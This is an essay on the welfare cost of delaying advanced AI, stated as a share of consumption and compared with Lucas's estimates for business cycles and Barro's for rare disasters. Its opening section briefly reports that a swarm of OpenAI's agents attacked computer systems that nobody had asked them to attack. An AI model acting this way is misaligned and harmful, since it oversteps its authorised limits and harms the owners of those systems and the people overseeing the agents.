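# The welfare cost of delaying AI, measured against business cycles and rare disasters

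## Stating a gain or loss as a share of consumption

Economists often state the cost of a bad event as the share of their consumption that people would give up to avoid it. Consumption is the goods and services that households use, such as food, housing, medical care and holidays. This measure allows very different events to be compared on one scale. In *Macroeconomic Priorities*, his 2003 presidential address to the American Economic Association, Robert Lucas found that Americans would give up almost none of their consumption to avoid ordinary recessions. Robert Barro (2009), in *Rare Disasters, Asset Prices, and Welfare Costs*, found that people would give up a large share to remove a small yearly chance of economic collapse.

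The loss from a delay in advanced AI could also be stated as a share of consumption. If AI will make people much richer and healthier, but these benefits arrive a year or two late, is the loss closer to that of a recession, or to that of a depression or a war?

### Why a year or two

The length of the delay comes from *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), an essay by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. He argued that the risk of something going seriously wrong would fall greatly if slowing down gained "an extra year or two" before AI models reach critical levels of capability, and developers spent that time on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend). He had changed his mind about speed because AI systems had begun to accelerate the building of their own successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems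 that nobody had asked them to attack. Under his proposal, training would continue, but companies would take the time to add safeguards, and outside evaluators would check that they had.

The essay also gives Amodei's view that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly raise economic growth. If he is right, postponing these gains by a year would cause a large loss of welfare.

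An earlier call for delay, an open letter in 2023, asked AI companies to pause the training of their strongest models for at least six months. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that Amodei did not sign it. He says the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, so a pause would have achieved little.

The delays that companies have adopted are much shorter than a year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in late November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would include a speed limit on AI improving itself, but called a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve future ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait and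 postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A six-week delay at one company need not delay AI worldwide if its rivals carry on.

A delay of about a year also roughly matches the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long a rival would need to catch up if the leading country stopped. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options, starting with a mandatory temporary pause on improving the most capable models. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) uses the one-year estimate to set a limit in his model, where any milestone in AI development can arrive at most twelve months late. Gan reports what customers lose and how far the risk of catastrophe falls,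 but he does not convert one into the other. A consumption measure is one way to attempt the conversion.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI. The welfare cost of never having a technology is different from the cost of getting it late, and can be far larger.

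### The consumption equivalent

Lucas begins with one consumer and two policies, A and B. The consumer gets consumption c_A under the first and c_B under the second, and prefers c_B. Write U for utility, a number that ranks outcomes by how good they are for this person. The welfare gain from moving from A to B is the number λ that solves

U((1 + λ)c_A) = U(c_B)

The consumption equivalent, λ, is the single percentage by which everything the person consumes under A must rise to make A exactly as good as B. It is useful in practice because it does not depend on the units of utility. Doubling every utility number leaves λ unchanged, since both sides of the equation double.

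In a two-period example, a person consumes 100 now and 100 later under path A, and 100 now and 121 later under path B. Utility is the sum of the logarithms of consumption in the two periods, a common choice. Raising path A's consumption by a share λ in both periods makes it as good as path B when (1 + λ)² × 100 × 100 = 100 × 121, which gives λ = 10 percent. A steady 110 in both periods is therefore as good as 100 followed by 121. The steady path has a slightly lower total (220 against 221), which the person accepts in exchange for even consumption.

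For a whole population, Lucas would compute the compensation for each person and add them up. This sum gives each dollar the same weight regardless of who receives it, which is a substantial choice when gains and losses fall on both rich and poor people. He also notes that one could state the compensation in only some goods, and that there is "no single, right way" to make the comparison.

### What a doubling is worth

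The logarithm in the example belongs to a family of formulas called power utility, or constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), which Lucas describes as almost universal in macroeconomics and public finance. The utility of consuming c in one year is

u(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or log c when γ = 1

The parameter γ (gamma) sets how fast extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. When consumption rises by 1 percent, the value of one more dollar falls by about γ percent. Lucas reports values from 1 to 4 in current use, and the choice within that range makes a large difference. The table uses the formula to compare how much a poor person who consumes $10,000 a year and a rich person who consumes $100,000 would each gain from extra consumption.

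| γ | One extra dollar: worth to the poor person relative to the rich one | A doubling of consumption: worth to the poor person relative to the rich one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times as much | the same |
| 2 | 100 times as much | 10 times as much |
| 4 | 10,000 times as much | 1,000 times as much |

Doubling the rich person's consumption takes ten times as many dollars as doubling the poor person's. When γ = 1, the extra dollars exactly offset the lower value of each dollar to the rich person, so both gain the same welfare, but when γ = 4 the rich person gains far less.

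The table can also describe one person before and after a tenfold rise in living standards, a reading that is relevant to AI. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so utility has no upper limit. It has one when γ is above 1. At γ = 2, the next doubling is worth as much as all later doublings combined, and at γ = 4 it is worth seven times as much. Someone who accepts γ = 4 can therefore expect an enormous boom and still think that most of its value lies in the first doubling, so the choice of γ has a large effect on the welfare cost of a delay.

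### Discounting

These calculations usually give less weight to later utility. Lucas divides the utility of year t by (1 + ρ)^t, where ρ (rho) is the time preference rate, the yearly rate at which future utility loses weight. At ρ = 2 percent, utility 35 years away counts half as much as utility today. If the second period of the example is 35 years away, the gain from path B falls from 10 percent to 6.6 percent, even though consumption in each period is unchanged.

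It is easy to confuse ρ with an interest rate. The interest rate discounts goods, and there are two reasons why a good is worth less later: people are impatient, and they expect to be richer by then, so that one more unit will matter less to them. A saver wants a return that makes up for both. Under power utility, with consumption growing at rate g, that gives the formula Lucas uses for the average return on capital:

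r = ρ + γg

Lucas puts the after-tax return r at about 5 percent and growth in consumption per person at about 2 percent. With these figures, ρ must be 3 percent if γ is 1, and 1 percent if γ is 2. A γ of 4 would need a ρ of minus 3 percent, meaning that people care more about their distant future than about today. Since ρ should be positive, Lucas concludes that γ can be at most 2.5. He thinks even 2.5 is too high, because it would imply larger interest rate gaps than actually exist between fast-growing economies such as Taiwan and mature ones such as the United States. The upper part of the range from 1 to 4 therefore fits badly with the returns that savers accept, at least under power utility.

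All this evidence is about how savers behave. Interest rates can't settle the ethical question of whether a government should discount the welfare of people not yet born as heavily as savers discount their own future welfare.

### Dislike of risk and dislike of unevenness

Power utility is awkward because it uses a single number, γ, to describe both aversion to risk and aversion to uneven consumption over time. Suppose one person knows that she will consume 50 this year and 100 next year. Another will consume the same amount in both years, but a coin toss beforehand decides whether it is 50 or 100. If neither person is impatient, the formula gives both prospects the same value whatever γ is, because it adds up the same utilities. At γ = 2, each prospect is as good as a certain 66.7 in both years.

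Real people may not feel the same way about lean years as they do about risk. Someone may willingly put up with lean years, as students do, and still pay a lot to avoid a gamble with their whole standard of living. Financial markets suggest that the difference is large. American stocks have historically returned about 6 percentage points a year more than bonds. Lucas cites work by Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott showing that, under power utility, risk aversion explains this gap only if γ is perhaps 50 or 100, while the formula for r allows a γ of at most 2.5.

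Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin, and separately Philippe Weil, responded by giving each attitude its own parameter. In Epstein–Zin preferences, γ measures only the dislike of risk, and a second parameter, θ (theta), measures the dislike of uneven consumption over time. Its inverse, 1/θ, is the intertemporal elasticity of substitution, which measures how willing people are to shift consumption from one date to another. The calculation first uses γ to replace the uncertain future with the sure outcome that would be equally good, then uses θ to weigh that outcome against consumption today. With γ = 4 and θ = 1, the coin toss is as good as a steady 60.6 and the uneven life is as good as a steady 70.7, so the two are no longer equally good.

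The extra parameter does not by itself make a γ of 50 or 100 believable. Lucas objects that nobody has found such values where they should appear, such as in the insurance deductibles people choose. Barro matches the returns on stocks and safe assets with a γ of only 3 to 4, using Epstein–Zin–Weil preferences and allowing for rare disasters.

The separation matters for AI because delay and catastrophe raise different issues. If the benefits are certain to come and only their timing is in question, the loss from delay depends mainly on θ. The chance that AI ends in catastrophe is a risk, and γ determines how heavily to weigh it. With power utility, anyone who raises γ to give catastrophe more weight also lowers the value placed on further growth in an already rich society.

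### A percentage of which path

A consumption equivalent means little unless the reader knows what it is a percentage of, because the same two paths can give different figures. In the two-period example, the move from A to B was a gain of 10 percent of path A. The reverse move is a loss of 9.1 percent of path B. If the gain from A to B is stated in second-period consumption alone, it is 21 percent.

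How long a loss lasts matters even more. Suppose people lose 10 percent of their consumption for one year and then return to where they would have been. With logarithmic utility and ρ = 2 percent, that is as bad as losing about 0.2 percent in every year forever. Comparing the one-year percentage directly with a permanent one therefore overstates the one-year loss by a factor of about fifty.

Published estimates are open to the same confusion. Studies that Lucas reviews found that abolishing American taxes on capital income would eventually raise consumption by 7.5 to 15 percent. But people would first have to consume less while they built up the extra capital, and counting those years reduced the gain to perhaps 2 to 4 percent of consumption in perpetuity. Lucas also reports work by Fernando Alvarez and Urban Jermann, who valued removing all uncertainty about consumption around its trend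 at roughly a hundred times as much as removing only cycles of eight years or less. Both estimates reflect the same attitude to risk, but they compare actual consumption with different alternative paths.

Barro states his cost of disasters as a cut in each year's GDP, which includes investment as well as consumption. Under one policy in Gan's model, an AI company does safety research before following its usual course of development. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of the company's services over five years, and all of it over the first two.

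The welfare cost of delaying AI can be stated as a percentage of at least three consumption paths: with AI on time, with AI late, and with no AI. If consumption at some date were three times as high with AI on time as with no AI, 1 percent of the first would equal 3 percent of the second.

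## Why smoothing recessions is worth little and faster growth much

Using the consumption equivalent, Robert Lucas estimated that removing every fluctuation around the American economy's long-run trend would be worth less than a tenth of a percent of consumption. But if growth fell by one percentage point forever, people would need about 20 percent more consumption to make up for it.

### Good years nearly offset bad ones

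Suppose a person would consume 100 every year in a steady economy. In an unsteady one, she consumes 103.2 in good years and 96.8 in bad years with equal probability, so her average is still 100. With logarithmic utility, a good year adds 0.0315 to her utility and a bad year subtracts 0.0325, for an average loss of 0.0005 a year. Consuming 99.95 every year would make her just as well off, so she would give up only about 0.05 percent of her consumption for a steady economy.

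She loses from the swing only because consumption matters slightly more to her when she has less of it. Economists call such a loss second order, meaning that it changes with the square of the swing. If the swing were ten times as large, from 132 down to 68, she would give up 5.3 percent of her consumption to avoid it, about a hundred times as much as before.

Lucas derives the general formula by writing consumption in year t as a steadily growing trend multiplied by a random factor:

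c_t = Ae^(μt) × e^(x − σ²/2)

Here μ is the growth rate, and x is a random number drawn independently each year from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The term −σ²/2 keeps the average of the random factor at 1, so average consumption stays on the trend. The steady alternative is the trend, Ae^(μt).

The next step is to raise the unsteady path by a share λ until it is as good as the steady one. With log utility, the expected utility of the raised path in year t is

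log(1 + λ) + log(Ae^(μt)) − σ²/2

The steady path gives log(Ae^(μt)). The two are equal when log(1 + λ) = σ²/2.

For other values of γ, the trend cancels from both sides of the equation and leaves

(1 + λ)^(1−γ) × E[e^((1−γ)(x − σ²/2))] = 1

where E stands for the average over all possible values of x. For a normal variable with mean zero, the average of e^(kx) is e^(k²σ²/2). Setting k = 1 − γ turns the second factor into e^(−γ(1−γ)σ²/2). Taking logs and dividing by 1 − γ gives log(1 + λ) = ½γσ². Since log(1 + λ) is very close to λ when λ is small,

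λ ≈ ½γσ²

The discount rate does not appear because the same equation holds in every year.

For his 2003 estimate, Lucas measured how far yearly American consumption per person deviated from a steady growth trend between 1947 and 2001, and found σ = 0.032. With γ = 1, the welfare cost is half of 0.032 squared, or about 0.05 percent of consumption. With γ = 4, the top of the range in common use, it is still only 0.2 percent. Thomas Tallarini's estimate reached 10 percent, but it used a γ of about 100, which he chose to match the returns on stocks. By comparison, Lucas estimated that cutting inflation from 10 percent to zero would be worth 1 percent of income.

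Lucas's first estimate, in the 1987 book *Models of Business Cycles*, was smaller, at 0.008 percent. Barlevy (2005), in *The cost of business cycles and the benefits of stabilization*, attributes the lower figure to the trend Lucas used, which bends to follow slow changes in growth. Such a trend absorbs the longer swings, so less counts as fluctuation, and σ came out at 0.013. The later σ is about two and a half times as large, which makes the cost about six times as large because the cost is proportional to σ². Papers that cite the 1987 book often give the later 0.05 percent figure by mistake.

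### What a percentage point of growth is worth

The value of growth comes from the same kind of calculation, but without any randomness. Take two paths that start at the same level and grow at different rates. Write Δμ for the difference between the growth rates, and β for the yearly discount factor, which equals 1/(1 + ρ). Under log utility, the gap in utility between the paths is Δμ after one year, 2Δμ after two years and tΔμ after t years. Adding up all these gaps, each discounted by β^t, gives

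Δμ × β/(1 − β)²

Raising the slower path by a share λ in every year adds log(1 + λ) to utility each year. The discounted total of that gain is log(1 + λ)/(1 − β). Setting the two totals equal gives

ln(1 + λ) = Δμ × β/(1 − β)

With β = 0.95, the multiplier β/(1 − β) is 19. Cutting growth from 3 to 2 percent makes Δμ equal to ln(1.03) − ln(1.02), or 0.0098. Multiplying by 19 gives 0.185, so λ, measured as a percentage of consumption on the slower path, is about 20 percent. Cutting growth from 3 to 1 percent makes λ about 45 percent. Both results match the figures in Lucas's 1987 book.

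The multiplier of 19 is the average number of years into the future, with each year weighted by its discount factor. After 19 years, a person whose consumption grew at 2 percent has 17 percent less than she would have had at 3 percent, so she needs 20 percent more consumption to catch up. With log utility, Lucas's interest rate figures imply a time preference rate of 3 percent. A person this patient gives later years more weight, which raises the multiplier to 33 and the increase in consumption needed to make up for one lost point of growth to 38 percent.

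For both changes, ln(1 + λ) is a discounted average of the yearly gaps in utility between two paths. Fluctuations produce gaps that change sign from year to year and nearly cancel out, while slower growth produces gaps that all have the same sign and widen every year. By this measure, removing all post-war fluctuations would be worth no more than raising yearly growth by about 0.003 of a percentage point.

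The growth figure assumes that the extra growth requires no sacrifice and lasts forever, which overstates what actual policies achieve. Faster growth may require people to save more or spend more on research, as in the capital tax studies. The figure also assumes log utility, under which every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare.

A delayed AI transition would keep consumption below the path it would otherwise have taken, with no unusually good years to make up for it, so the argument that recessions reduce welfare only slightly does not apply. The 20 percent figure does not apply either, because growth in Lucas's example is permanently slower and a delay is temporary.

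### Recessions as shortfalls

Lucas's formula compares an unsteady path with a steady one that has the same average. A policy that prevented recessions but kept the booms would also raise the average. Suppose the person in the first example consumes 96.8 in bad years but only 100 in the others. Steady consumption of 100 would be worth 1.6 percent to her, about thirty times the earlier figure. Nearly all of this gain comes from restoring the consumption she was missing in bad years.

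In 1988, Bradford DeLong and Lawrence Summers treated recessions as temporary drops below what the economy could produce. Barlevy calculates that their view implies a cost of 1.6 to 1.9 percent of consumption. He also reports Cohen's estimate of 1 percent, which used a similar assumption.

The rival view is that the economy's capacity to produce goes up and down. Lucas points to work by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, whose model's only shocks are random changes in technology, yet it produces nearly as much variation in output and consumption as the American data show. People in the model respond to these changes as well as they can, so a bad year leaves no shortfall for the government to fill, and a policy that smoothed output would make people worse off. Most economists would probably place real recessions between these two accounts, so a cost above 0.05 percent is easy to believe even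 without any change to preferences.

### Shocks that last

In Lucas's model, below-trend consumption this year doesn't help predict consumption next year. In reality, bad years often follow one another, and some losses may never be recovered.

Suppose instead that every shock is permanent. A bad year then lowers consumption in all later years too, much as a spell of slow growth would. The shocks also accumulate, so consumption ten years ahead is far harder to predict than consumption next year. Under log utility with β = 0.95, a permanent shock lowers welfare 20 times as much as a temporary one of the same size because its effects last, which is also why growth is so valuable.

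Maurice Obstfeld studied this case in *Evaluating Risky Consumption Paths* (1994). He pointed out that under power utility, a higher γ makes people more averse to each year's risk but, when consumption is growing, also makes them care less about later years, when most of the harm from a lasting shock falls. He used Epstein–Zin preferences to separate the two effects. According to Barlevy's survey, Obstfeld's estimates range from 0.02 to 0.5 percent when each year's shock is independent of the last, and from 0.01 to 1.8 percent when shocks are permanent.

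Given the factor of 20, that is a surprisingly small increase. Reis (2005), in *The Time-Series Properties of Aggregate Consumption*, traced it to the discounting. Obstfeld had set ρ at 5 percent and θ, the dislike of uneven consumption over time, between 2 and 20. Those values imply that savers earn somewhere between 9 and 49 percent a year after tax. At such returns, harm that arrives decades from now counts for almost nothing. Reis took the return from data instead, at roughly 4 to 5 percent, and subtracted consumption growth of 2.2 percent. This left a gap, r − g, of about 2 percent. His formula for the cost is

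λ ≈ ½γσ² / (r − g + 1 − η²)

where σ now measures the size of one year's new shock, and η is the share of a deviation from trend that survives into the following year. The table applies the formula with r − g = 2 percent and the size of the yearly shock held fixed.

| η | Time for half of a shock to fade | Cost relative to η = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | gone by the next year | 1 |
| 0.8 | 3 years | 2.7 |
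| 0.9 | 7 years | 4.9 |
| 0.95 | 14 years | 8.7 |
| 1 | never | 51 |

One year's new shock is smaller than the total distance from trend, so Lucas's estimate can't simply be multiplied by the factor of 51. In Reis's data, the standard deviation is 1.1 percent for the yearly shock and 2.8 percent for the distance from trend. At γ = 1, the welfare cost of permanent shocks is therefore about 0.3 percent of consumption, eight times what Lucas's assumption gives with the same data.

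The estimated cost depends heavily on η. A simple regression on American data from 1947 to 2003 gives an η of 0.92 and a cost as small as Lucas's. But regressions on short samples tend to understate how long shocks last. Even if shocks were permanent, the estimated η would fall below 1 about two times in three. Reis ran standard statistical tests and could not rule out permanent shocks. He also found that a year of weak consumption growth tends to precede another, so a shock's effect builds before it levels off. Allowing for all this, he put the cost between 0.5 and 5 percent of consumption. The low end assumes mild risk aversion and heavier discounting of the future.

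As Reis says, this is the welfare cost of all uncertainty about future consumption, and much of that uncertainty concerns long-run growth. Alvarez and Jermann inferred from asset prices that removing all variation around trend was worth about 30 percent of consumption, a hundred times the 0.3 percent they found for removing short cycles. Lucas drew on their result to defend his own, arguing that long-term risk may greatly reduce welfare but that governments can't do much about it with the tools they use against recessions.

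I find no conflict here between Lucas and Reis about ordinary recessions.

Reis's range and the 0.05 percent estimate measure different things. Uncertainty about when and by how much AI will raise growth is uncertainty about the long run, so Reis's range is a better guide to its welfare cost.

### Fluctuations that slow growth

Because growth is worth so much, recessions would greatly reduce welfare if they slowed it even slightly. Barlevy has proposed that they could do so through firms' uneven investment in new knowledge. If a rushed burst of investment yields less per dollar than steady spending, an economy that alternates between bursts and lulls will grow more slowly than one that spends the same total evenly. He estimates that stabilization would be worth 7.5 to 8 percent of consumption through this channel. By the log utility formula with β = 0.95, only about 0.4 of a percentage point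 of extra growth would produce a gain of that size.

Other growth studies in Barlevy's survey found much smaller gains from stability. Matheron and Maury estimated 0.1 to 0.5 percent, and Epaulard and Pommeret estimated at most 0.3 percent. In their models, stability changes how much people invest. Higher investment speeds up growth, but it requires people to consume less today, which offsets much of the gain. In Barlevy's model, stability raises growth without extra investment.

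Lucas called this line of work promising, but objected that the large estimate depends on a single number, how quickly returns fall when firms invest a lot at once, and that there is little evidence about it. The objection is serious because, under the log utility formula, if the true effect on growth is half as large, the welfare cost is also roughly half as large.

### How much policy has already removed

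Post-war consumption was fairly steady partly because governments tried to steady it. Lucas gave economists some of the credit and asked only what further smoothing could add. He thought that better monetary and fiscal policy could remove at most 30 percent of the remaining short-run variation. Matthew Shapiro and Mark Watson found that shocks with no lasting effect on output, the kind that monetary policy might offset, explained less than 30 percent of its short-run variance. Prescott attributed about 84 percent of the variation in output to technology. Applying the 30 percent limit to Alvarez and Jermann's 0.3 percent gives a possible gain of about 0.1 percent of consumption.

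In *The Welfare Costs of Business Cycles Unveiled*, Barros, Gomes and Luduvice (2023) tried to estimate what past smoothing had been worth, using American consumption per person from 1835 to 2019. The standard deviation of its yearly growth was 4.6 percentage points before 1947 and 1.8 points afterwards. They assumed that the underlying shocks stayed the same size, that policy before 1947 removed 20 percent of each shock, and that better policy explains the whole improvement. On these assumptions, the standard deviation without any policy would have been 5.75 points, and post-war policy removed about 69 percent of each shock.

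At γ = 2.5, the estimated cost of fluctuations without stabilization policy is 11 percent of consumption. Existing policy yields a benefit of about 9 percent, leaving 1.8 percent still to gain. These figures assume long-lasting shocks. If each shock lasts only a year, the total cost falls to 1.3 percent and the remaining gain to 0.4 percent.

The 9 percent figure probably overstates the effect of policy. Barros and colleagues acknowledge that the economy changed in other ways after the war, such as by moving from farming towards services. Christina Romer had also shown that poor early data made pre-war unemployment look more volatile than it was. In a further test, Barros and colleagues let the strength of policy vary from year to year, and it stayed between about 65 and 77 percent. But this test is inconclusive because it still attributes every change in volatility to policy. The result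 does not depend heavily on the Great Depression, since ending the early period in 1930 lowered the total cost by only about one percentage point.

Barlevy's overall judgement is compatible with both sets of figures. He thinks Lucas greatly underestimated the cost of post-war fluctuations but may still have been right that more aggressive stabilization would bring little benefit.

### What people say they would pay

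These estimates all use a model to work out what people would pay. Georgarakos, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Costly Are Business Cycle Volatility and Inflation?*, asked people directly, surveying households in the United States, South Korea and eleven euro area countries in mid-2024. Each respondent read one of five versions of the question, chosen at random. Some versions described the uncertainty in growth over the next year or the next five years, while others described or plotted 30 years of ups and downs in GDP and unemployment. They then said how much of their spending they would give up for a stable economy.

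The average answer was 6 percent, more than a hundred times Lucas's figure. *What would you pay to eliminate business cycles or inflation?*, an early summary by the same researchers, gave 5 to 6 percent. Only about one person in ten would pay nothing. Country averages ranged from 3.6 percent in the Netherlands to 7.9 percent in South Korea. People who had lived through more volatile times generally offered more.

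People often say they would pay more than they really would. Georgarakos and colleagues consider cutting the answers by a third to allow for this, which would leave about 4 percent. Many respondents also seem to have been unsure, since roughly 45 percent of the answers were multiples of five. Willingness to pay is lower in countries with less past volatility, but the fitted line still gives 2.2 percent for a country with no volatility, where there would be nothing to remove. Georgarakos and colleagues suggest that people may be inflating their answers by about that much, or that business cycles have costs that consumption does not capture.

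Some survey evidence supports the second explanation. In August 2025 the researchers asked about 1,700 Americans why business cycles were a problem. The most common concern was being able to afford food and other necessities, followed by fast-rising prices and harm to friends and family. Lucas's formula describes an average consumer whose spending dips by a few percent, so it leaves out the person who loses a job and can't pay for groceries. It also leaves out inflation, which many respondents associate with bad economic times.

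The survey also asked about inflation. On average, people would give up about 5 percent of their consumption to lower inflation by 7 percentage points, whereas Lucas valued a 10-point reduction at 1 percent of income. The average answers to the survey's two questions were nearly the same, even though Lucas's models value the two changes very differently. Some respondents may have named a round sum they would pay for a secure and affordable life, and would have named a similar sum for either question.

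## Why a small chance of economic collapse is costly

Robert Barro estimated that people would give up about a fifth of output every year to eliminate a less than 2 percent yearly risk of economic collapse. That is hundreds of times Lucas's estimate for ordinary recessions. Barro's figure is larger mostly because output falls further in a collapse and because he assumes that the economy never recovers the lost output.

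### A puzzle in stock returns

Barro's work on disasters began with the gap between stock and bond returns. A model like Lucas's can explain that gap only with an implausibly high γ, because consumption varies so little in ordinary years that owning shares adds little to a household's risk.

In 1988 the economist Thomas Rietz suggested that investors fear a kind of crash that does not appear in the post-war American data. Suppose there is a small chance each year that consumption and share values both fall by 40 percent. With γ = 4, an extra dollar is then worth 7.7 times as much as before the crash (1/0.6⁴). Because shares lose value when people most need money, investors will hold them only if they offer high returns in normal times. Investors will also accept a very low return on a government bond that keeps its value through the crash. Rietz could therefore explain high stock returns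 and low interest rates with the same assumption.

Mehra and Prescott, who first described the puzzle, replied that Rietz needed historical evidence of such crashes. According to *Rare Macroeconomic Disasters* (Barro and Ursua, 2011), most research in the 1990s looked for other explanations.

### Sixty collapses in a century

Barro (2006), in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, searched long records of GDP per person in 35 countries for falls of at least 15 percent over consecutive years and found 60. Twenty of the countries were members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries; eight others were in Latin America and seven in Asia.

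| Cause | Collapses | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|
| Second World War | 18 | 64% (Germany, Greece) |
| Great Depression | 16 | 36% (Uruguay) |
| First World War | 13 | 35% (Austria, Finland) |
| Later depressions in Latin America and Asia | 11 | 30% (Peru) |
| Spanish Civil War | 2 | 31% (Spain) |

Barro counted 60 economic collapses in 35 countries over 100 years, which gives each country a 1.7 percent chance of collapse a year. The falls ranged from 15 to 64 percent and averaged 29 percent. The only U.S. collapse he counted was the 31 percent fall between 1929 and 1933. He left out five falls that followed the world wars, including a 28 percent fall in the United States after 1944. Those falls came from cuts in military spending, and household spending did not drop in most of them.

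No country has had enough collapses for its risk to be estimated from its own history, so Barro assumes that all 35 countries faced the same risk in every year of the century. The estimate is also imprecise because three global events account for 47 of the 60 collapses, and three events in a century are weak evidence about how often such events occur. The true probability could plausibly be half or twice the estimated 1.7 percent.

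Barro and José Ursúa later built a larger dataset, with GDP for 40 countries and consumption for 28, and lowered the threshold for a collapse to 10 percent. They found 183 collapses in GDP and 125 in consumption. The yearly probability rose to about 3.7 percent and the mean fall shrank to about 21 percent, as expected with a lower threshold. The 2008 financial crisis added no collapses, though the closest cases in their samples were falls of 9 percent.

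### How the model works

In Barro's model, output per person, Y, changes from one year to the next according to

log Y_(t+1) = log Y_t + m + u_(t+1) + v_(t+1)

Here m, growth in a normal year, is 2.5 percent. The term u is an ordinary fluctuation with a standard deviation σ of 2 percent. The term v is usually zero, but with probability p = 1.7 percent it equals log(1 − b), where b is the share of output lost in a disaster. Barro takes the possible values of b from the 60 historical falls. People consume everything the economy produces, so consumption falls by the same share as output. Disasters reduce average growth, g, to about 2 percent.

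Each year's output starts from the level of the year before, so every shock is permanent. A country that loses 30 percent of its output goes back to growing at 2.5 percent but stays 30 percent below its old path.

Barro uses Epstein–Zin preferences, with γ = 4 for the dislike of risk, θ = 0.5 for the dislike of uneven consumption over time, and ρ = 5.2 percent for impatience. He chose each value for a different reason:

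- With γ = 4, unlevered stocks (shares in firms without debt) return 5.9 percentage points more than safe assets. Ordinary fluctuations account for less than 0.2 of a point of this.
- The value of θ follows a study by Jonathan Gruber, who used differences in tax rates to estimate how people shift consumption over time. When θ is below 1, stock prices in the model fall as risk rises, which fits the usual view of markets. Other studies suggest a much higher θ, but Barro argues that they are biased.
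- Barro set ρ so that the safe interest rate would be 1 percent, the average return on government bills in eleven rich countries since 1880. The model's low interest rate is therefore not a test that it has passed.

Barro credits Andrew Atkeson and Christopher Phelan with the principle behind this approach. If a model gets the market price of risk badly wrong, its estimate of the welfare cost of risk is probably wrong too. This is a reason to doubt Lucas's estimate, because his model gets the market price of risk badly wrong.

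The principle supports γ = 4 only if fear of disasters is why stocks pay more than bonds. Economists have other explanations, such as uncertainty about long-run growth, or risks to individual incomes that people cannot insure against. Barro's basic model also understates how much stock returns vary. In the model, they vary no more than output does, but in the larger dataset their standard deviation is 32 percent a year, compared with 6 percent for GDP growth. Later models narrow this gap by letting the probability of disaster change over time.

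### Why the worst collapses dominate

A disaster multiplies lifetime utility by (1 − b)^(1−γ). Utility is negative when γ is above 1, so a larger factor means lower utility. At γ = 4 the factor is 1/(1 − b)³, which rises steeply as b approaches 1.

Some of this harm is the average loss of output. Barro's main estimate holds average growth fixed to isolate the cost of risk, so he subtracts 1 + (γ − 1)b from the multiple. The last column of the table shows how much each fall counts after this subtraction.

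| Output lost | (1 − b)^(−3) | Contribution to the cost of risk (15 percent fall = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.6 | 1 |
| 29% | 2.8 | 5 |
| 45% | 6.0 | 21 |
| 64% | 21.4 | 104 |

A fall of 64 percent is about four times as large as a fall of 15 percent, but it adds about a hundred times as much to the cost. Across all 60 collapses, the average of (1 − b)^(−3) is 4.05. Ten countries lost 45 percent or more, all of them around the Second World War, and their collapses account for about half of this average and three-quarters of what remains after the subtraction.

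### From risk to a share of output

Barro's formula becomes easier to follow after a rearrangement. Let s be the growth rate of a perfectly safe economy that people would find exactly as good as the risky one:

s = g − ½γσ² − p[E(1 − b)^(1−γ) − 1 − (γ − 1)E(b)]/(γ − 1)

Average growth is 2 percent. Ordinary fluctuations subtract ½ × 4 × 0.02², or 0.08 percentage points, and disasters subtract 0.017 × (4.05 − 1 − 0.87)/3, or 1.24 points. This leaves s at about 0.7 percent, so a safe economy growing at 0.7 percent a year would be as good as a risky one that averages 2 percent.

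The next step turns lost growth into a share of output. Barro uses the price-dividend ratio, V, which is the price of a claim on all future output divided by this year's output. In his model,

1/V = ρ − (1 − θ)s

With the rounded numbers, 1/V is 0.052 − 0.5 × 0.0068 = 0.0486, so V is 20.6, compared with 20.7 from Barro's unrounded inputs. V works like the multiplier of 19 in the log utility formula for growth, so an extra 0.1 percentage point of growth every year is worth about 2.1 percent of output.

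Removing disasters raises s by 1.24 points, which lowers 1/V from 0.0483 to 0.0421. Write V* for the new ratio. Lifetime utility depends on Y × V^(1/(1−θ)), so people are equally well off in the safer economy if its output is Y*, where

Y*/Y = (V/V*)^(1/(1−θ)) = (0.0421/0.0483)² = 0.76

People would accept 24 percent less output every year if they never had to face a disaster again. That figure is a share of output on the disaster-free path. Lucas's measure is how much consumption on the risky path would have to rise to compensate people for the risk of disasters. By that measure, the figure is 32 percent.

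In Barro's model, removing only ordinary fluctuations is worth 1.6 percent of output, one-fifteenth as much as removing disasters. Lucas's formula, ½γσ², gives 0.08 percent with the same risk aversion (γ) and volatility (σ). Barro's figure is about 20 times as large because the shocks in his model are permanent.

These figures include lost consumption but not deaths. They also hold average growth at 2 percent. If ending disasters raised average growth by the half a percentage point that disasters now subtract, the gain would be 32.5 percent of output. The gain rises to 35.7 percent in a version of the model where people respond to the lower risk by saving and investing more.

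The 24 percent is the value of removing the risk permanently. By the same formula, removing it for one year is worth only about 1.2 percent of output in every later year, or 1.7 percent with the average loss included. A measure that makes AI safer for one year is therefore worth much less than one that makes it safer permanently.

### Why the published figure is 20 percent

Barro's 2009 article gives the cost of disasters as "around 20 percent", and the summary of the 2007 working paper also says 20 percent. The working paper's detailed results are 16.1 percent at γ = 3.5 and 24.0 percent at γ = 4, so 20 percent is probably a round figure for that range.

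An earlier draft, *On the Welfare Costs of Consumption Uncertainty* (Barro, 2006), also reported the round figure of about 20 percent, using power utility with γ and θ both equal to 4. With that draft's inputs, the formula gives 17 percent if average growth stays fixed and 21 percent if it rises. These versions differ by a few points because of modelling choices, and the differences are small compared with the uncertainty about γ.

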